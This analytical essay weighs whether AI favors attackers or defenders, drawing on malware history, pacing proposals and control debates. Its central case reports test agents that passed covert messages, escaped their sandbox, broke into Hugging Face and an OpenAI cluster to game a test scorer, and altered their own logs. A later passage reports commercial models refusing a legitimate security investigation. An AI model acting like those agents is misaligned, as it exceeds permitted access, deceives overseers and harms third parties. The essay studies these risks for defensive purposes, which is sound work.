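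Companies need a common measure to apply such a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is convenient because a company can calculate it for any language model without designing a test for each dangerous ability.

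Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. For example, such a limit would treat two models with the same perplexity alike, even if one had practiced breaking into networks far more and become much more useful to attackers.

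Kaplan objects to the measure rather than to pacing development. A limit meant to protect software could instead use tests of hacking ability such as Zero Energy, but a single test goes out of date quickly. KBY Technologies reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time anyone used it.

Sharing such figures is also risky if no agreement follows. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger increases when developers know more about each other's capabilities, because a developer that knows it is only slightly behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to win. Under a binding limit, developers can use the same information to check that nobody is cheating.

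The proposal would help defenders most if it included the developers of open-weight models. If only the leading American companies stopped at a limit, developers six months behind them would reach it about six months later. Defenders would have had those six months anyway, but attackers would have no stronger closed model to steal or rent in the meantime. If the other developers also stopped at the limit, defenders would have until somebody passed it, which could be long enough to repair even systems that take years to fix.

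## How far malware is a guide to advanced AI

A company that loses its files to ransomware can often restore a backup, fix the security flaw and resume work. Most of what people know about how defenders improve comes from recoverable losses like this. Advanced AI might cause losses that nobody can recover from, and those losses might occur outside software.

### Defenses that have to work the first time

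Microsoft switched on the Windows firewall after years of expensive worms, and its customers could still benefit from it. If an attack killed a large part of humanity or permanently took control away from people, defenders would have no later chance to use what they had learned.

A defense that must never fail is harder to build when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts and a defense has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, one attempt succeeds. A company that loses $1 million to it can recover. But if a single success is final, the chance of surviving all 100 attempts is only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that to 90 percent requires a defense that stops about 99.9 percent of attempts.

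Forty years without a catastrophic cyberattack are also only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 7 percent a year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 40 years. The record alone is therefore not enough to confidently rule out an annual risk that high, which would mean roughly even odds of a catastrophe each decade. And the attackers in that record were people, most of whom wanted money and had no reason to destroy the society they were stealing from.

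Some of the malware record still applies to advanced AI. Virus writers tested their work against the products they meant to evade, owners were slow to patch, and security teams ignored alarms. None of that depended on the losses being recoverable. The reassuring part of the record, that defenders eventually catch up, may not apply. The firewall and memory-safe languages are the kind of defense that could work the first time, because nobody has to recognize the attack, but vendors introduced them 16 to 33 years after the first large attacks.

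This difference strengthens the argument for racing in one way and weakens it in another. Protection that exists before the attack becomes more valuable, but premise 3, that protection holds against attackers with equal tools, becomes harder to believe when nobody has tested the protection in a real attack.

Optimists reply that smaller failures will come first. An AI with hostile goals might act early, at poor odds, because it expects its developer to replace it within months. An AI that waited until it was sure to win would give no such warning. A warning also helps only if people notice it and change what they are doing.

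### Protective AI that acts against its owners

Antivirus software can fail, and an attacker can turn it against its user, but it has no aims. An AI that plans and acts for days at a time may do things its owners would have forbidden.

In July 2026 this happened at OpenAI, which describes it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw to obtain a hidden answer. It ran the models on isolated virtual computers and left off many of the safeguards it puts on its products, because it wanted to know the most they could do. In outline, the following happened:

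1. AI agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave each other messages in a shared storage system, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.
2. They used previously unknown flaws in that system to reach the internet.
3. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data.
4. They then broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

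Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said, when it first disclosed its involvement, that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but they had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past, so the attack gained them nothing.

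This is weak evidence that AI systems will seek power for its own sake. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and some refused to take part because they judged the intrusion unethical. The episode is much stronger evidence that a capable AI can pursue a narrow goal far beyond what its owner intended. A protective AI told to keep intruders out of a network also has a narrow goal.

Karnofsky warned that developers would be biased toward thinking their own systems were safe. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what the message board meant. They rebuilt the storage system, which happened to erase the board, and let testing resume. By July 8 the agents had built another.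 These facts fit Karnofsky's warning, but they are clearer evidence of missed signals than of what anyone at OpenAI believed.

The incident counts against premise 4, that building protective AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker was the defender's own AI. It also weakens the case for racing, because a hurried developer has less time to look for signs like those in May.

OpenAI replies that safeguards work when switched on. In a later test, the settings it uses for ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors, so the estimate may overstate how well they would have worked. A hundredfold reduction can also leave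 many attacks. If 1 agent in 10 attacked without safeguards and 1 in 1,000 with them, a company running 100,000 agents would still have about 100 that attacked.

The aftermath gives some support to people who expect to learn from smaller failures. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

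### What corresponds to a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from software security. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and can reach every copy of the program over the internet. Most other fields have nothing nearly as good, even allowing for the patching delays described earlier. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time.

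In biology, the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine. Researchers have tried for decades to make vaccines against some viruses, such as HIV, without success, and a vaccine that works still has to be given to each person individually. Knowing how to attack is also less useful for defense than it is in software. A defender can use a program that finds a flaw to learn what to fix, but, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Premise 4 is therefore harder to defend for an AI that understands weapons than for one that understands software.

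Buterin's air filters are more like the firewall, because they work without identifying the germ. They also have to reach nearly everyone. If each person infects 18 others, as with a disease about as contagious as measles, the same arithmetic as for worms shows that cleaner air has to prevent about 95 percent of infections to end the outbreak. That coverage is harder to reach with filters, which have to be installed building by building, than with the firewall, which Microsoft could put on most Windows XP computers with one update.

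*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that there is "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". He thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Buterin expects much more from the technology. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that if AI has cured cancer and aging by 2029, people should have wearable devices by mid-2030 that make and inject protection against any infection. He concedes that his arguments about biology do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). Even if he is right about 2030, people would need other protection until then.

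Manipulation is even harder to patch, because it exploits habits that people have good reasons to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. A company can make its staff call back before sending money, but few people would want to call back every time a relative phones.

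Software that detects AI-written text or speech could help, but attackers can screen their output against it, much as crypting services screened malware against antivirus. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people detect fake news written by AI. When they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples.

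These examples weaken premises 2 and 3 outside software. Shevlane and Dafoe still expect some technical fix, rule or change of habit to counter many kinds of misuse, but they argue that such remedies will on average cost more and spread more slowly than software patches.

### Rules that bind one side

An AI that does what its owners want has to obey the law, because its owners are liable if it does not. It is generally not allowed to break into someone else's computer to shut down a dangerous AI there. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money.

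Malware defenders have already encountered this limit. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia entered computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It also clogged networks, and its author's apparently good intentions did not make it legal. Courts can grant exceptions, but they take time. In April 2021, about six weeks after a series of attacks on mail servers became public, the US Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI remove backdoors from hundreds of the servers without first asking their owners.

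A lack of trust could also limit protective AI. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones, partly because people would not trust the good AIs with enough authority and responsible owners would hesitate to use them aggressively. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve the problem. The measures that might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building out-of-control AIs, and Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to adopt them.

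After the break-in at Hugging Face, though, a company would have good reason to refuse an AI permission to enter other people's networks. If Byrnes is right, this caution protects people from their own AI but makes that AI less useful against someone else's.

Hugging Face encountered a milder version of the problem while investigating an intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI-assisted monitoring first noticed the intrusion. Commercial models refused to help it investigate because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The intruder, Hugging Face noted, was "bound by no usage policy". Using an open-weight model, the company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

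This handicap is easy to reduce. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack, and OpenAI later admitted the company to its program for trusted security users. The law also favors defenders, who can raise money openly, ask the police for help and obtain court orders like the one against stolen copies of Cobalt Strike.

Defenders also need no special permission to fix security flaws in their own systems, and Buterin prefers protecting possible victims to hunting for attackers. One objection in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post is that, in the scenario Buterin was answering, nobody may be able to build tools that resist an AI's persuasion until 2028. By then, a misaligned AI might already be undermining anyone who tries.

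### Advantages that earlier defenders lacked

In some ways, the history of malware is too pessimistic a guide to advanced AI. An antivirus company could recognize a virus but could not repair the flawed program that let it in, whereas AI can do both. One AI system found 77 percent of the planted flaws in DARPA's 2025 contest, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

It patched about four-fifths of them, well above the half that defenders need in the first section's toy calculation. At that rate, if both sides' tools found 99 percent of flaws instead of 77, the attacker's usable flaws would fall from about 30 to 21. However, models did much worse on the six complicated flaws that Mierczuk and colleagues chose. When AI can prove that a program has a certain property, a cleverer attacker gains nothing by attacking that property.

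AI may also be cheap enough for organizations that never had security staff. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to run them. Advanced AI could do that work itself. The essay still treats ten years as a naive estimate of how long AI will take to spread, compared with about 20 for the personal computer. Even two years would be several times as long as the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the leading ones in AISI's hacking tests.

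*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects, more basically, that growing investment in defense can bring the expected benefits only if companies actually invest. If attackers spend something and a company spends nothing, the attackers win. A dentist's office might pay $50 a month for an AI that manages its security, even if it would never pay a specialist's salary. But somebody has to decide to buy the AI, give it control of the computers and keep paying. Vendors could avoid this by including the AI with other products, as Microsoft did with the firewall.

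### Whether one strong defense makes up for a weak one

AI could give attackers new methods in many fields at once. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin asked Buterin about an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai's objection is that AI will probably speed up research in many directions, and if even one of them favors attackers strongly enough, that could be sufficient to destroy humanity.

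Buterin replied that a strong defense in one domain can make up for a weak one in another. Cannons defeated castles, he said, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He added that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligent AI wins by hacking.

Critics answer that nuclear weapons have shifted war much further in attackers' favor, and that secure software does not protect anyone from an airborne virus. Who is right depends on whether an attacker has to succeed in both domains or only one. Suppose a hacking attack and a biological attack each have an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding, and better software reduces the hacking attack's chance to 2 percent.

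| | Attacker needs both | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Before software improves | 4% | 36% |
| After software improves | 0.4% | 21.6% |

Buterin's claim holds in the first column. A misaligned AI that has to hack its way out of its developer's network before it can order biological materials must complete both steps, so better software cuts the danger by 90 percent. The second column is closer to the case of a person who already has a laboratory and doesn't have to hack anything. The malware record suggests that attackers would move toward whichever route stayed open, as criminals did when Microsoft blocked macros.

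Buterin himself was fairly cautious about this. He thought technology might eventually settle at a point that is reasonable for defense, but that the transition could be difficult and some sectors might have to slow down.

### What the record leaves out

The record is incomplete even as a history of malware, and the gaps distort it. An attacker who tries a closed connection and gives up leaves at most an unread log entry. If someone decided not to write a worm because of the Windows firewall, there is no trace of that worm. Defenses that close off a method of attack therefore probably prevented more harm than anyone can demonstrate.

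Undiscovered intrusions have the opposite effect and make detection look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 200 intrusions, and investigators later learn of 10 that it missed. It will appear to have caught 90 percent, but it actually caught 45 percent.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many intrusions they have missed. Suppose two teams search the same networks separately, and one finds 60 intrusions and the other 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 60, so its 50 are probably about half of all the intrusions, which puts the total at about 100. The two teams together found 80, so about 20 remain hidden. But this assumes that intrusions missed by one team are no harder for the other to find, and a skilled intruder is likely to evade both.

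AI agents could leave an even less complete record. OpenAI's agents posted their first message on May 12, and the company did not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. Forlini reports that the agents put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their own actions. METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct much of what happened because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Investigators would not normally have such transcripts for an attacker's AI.
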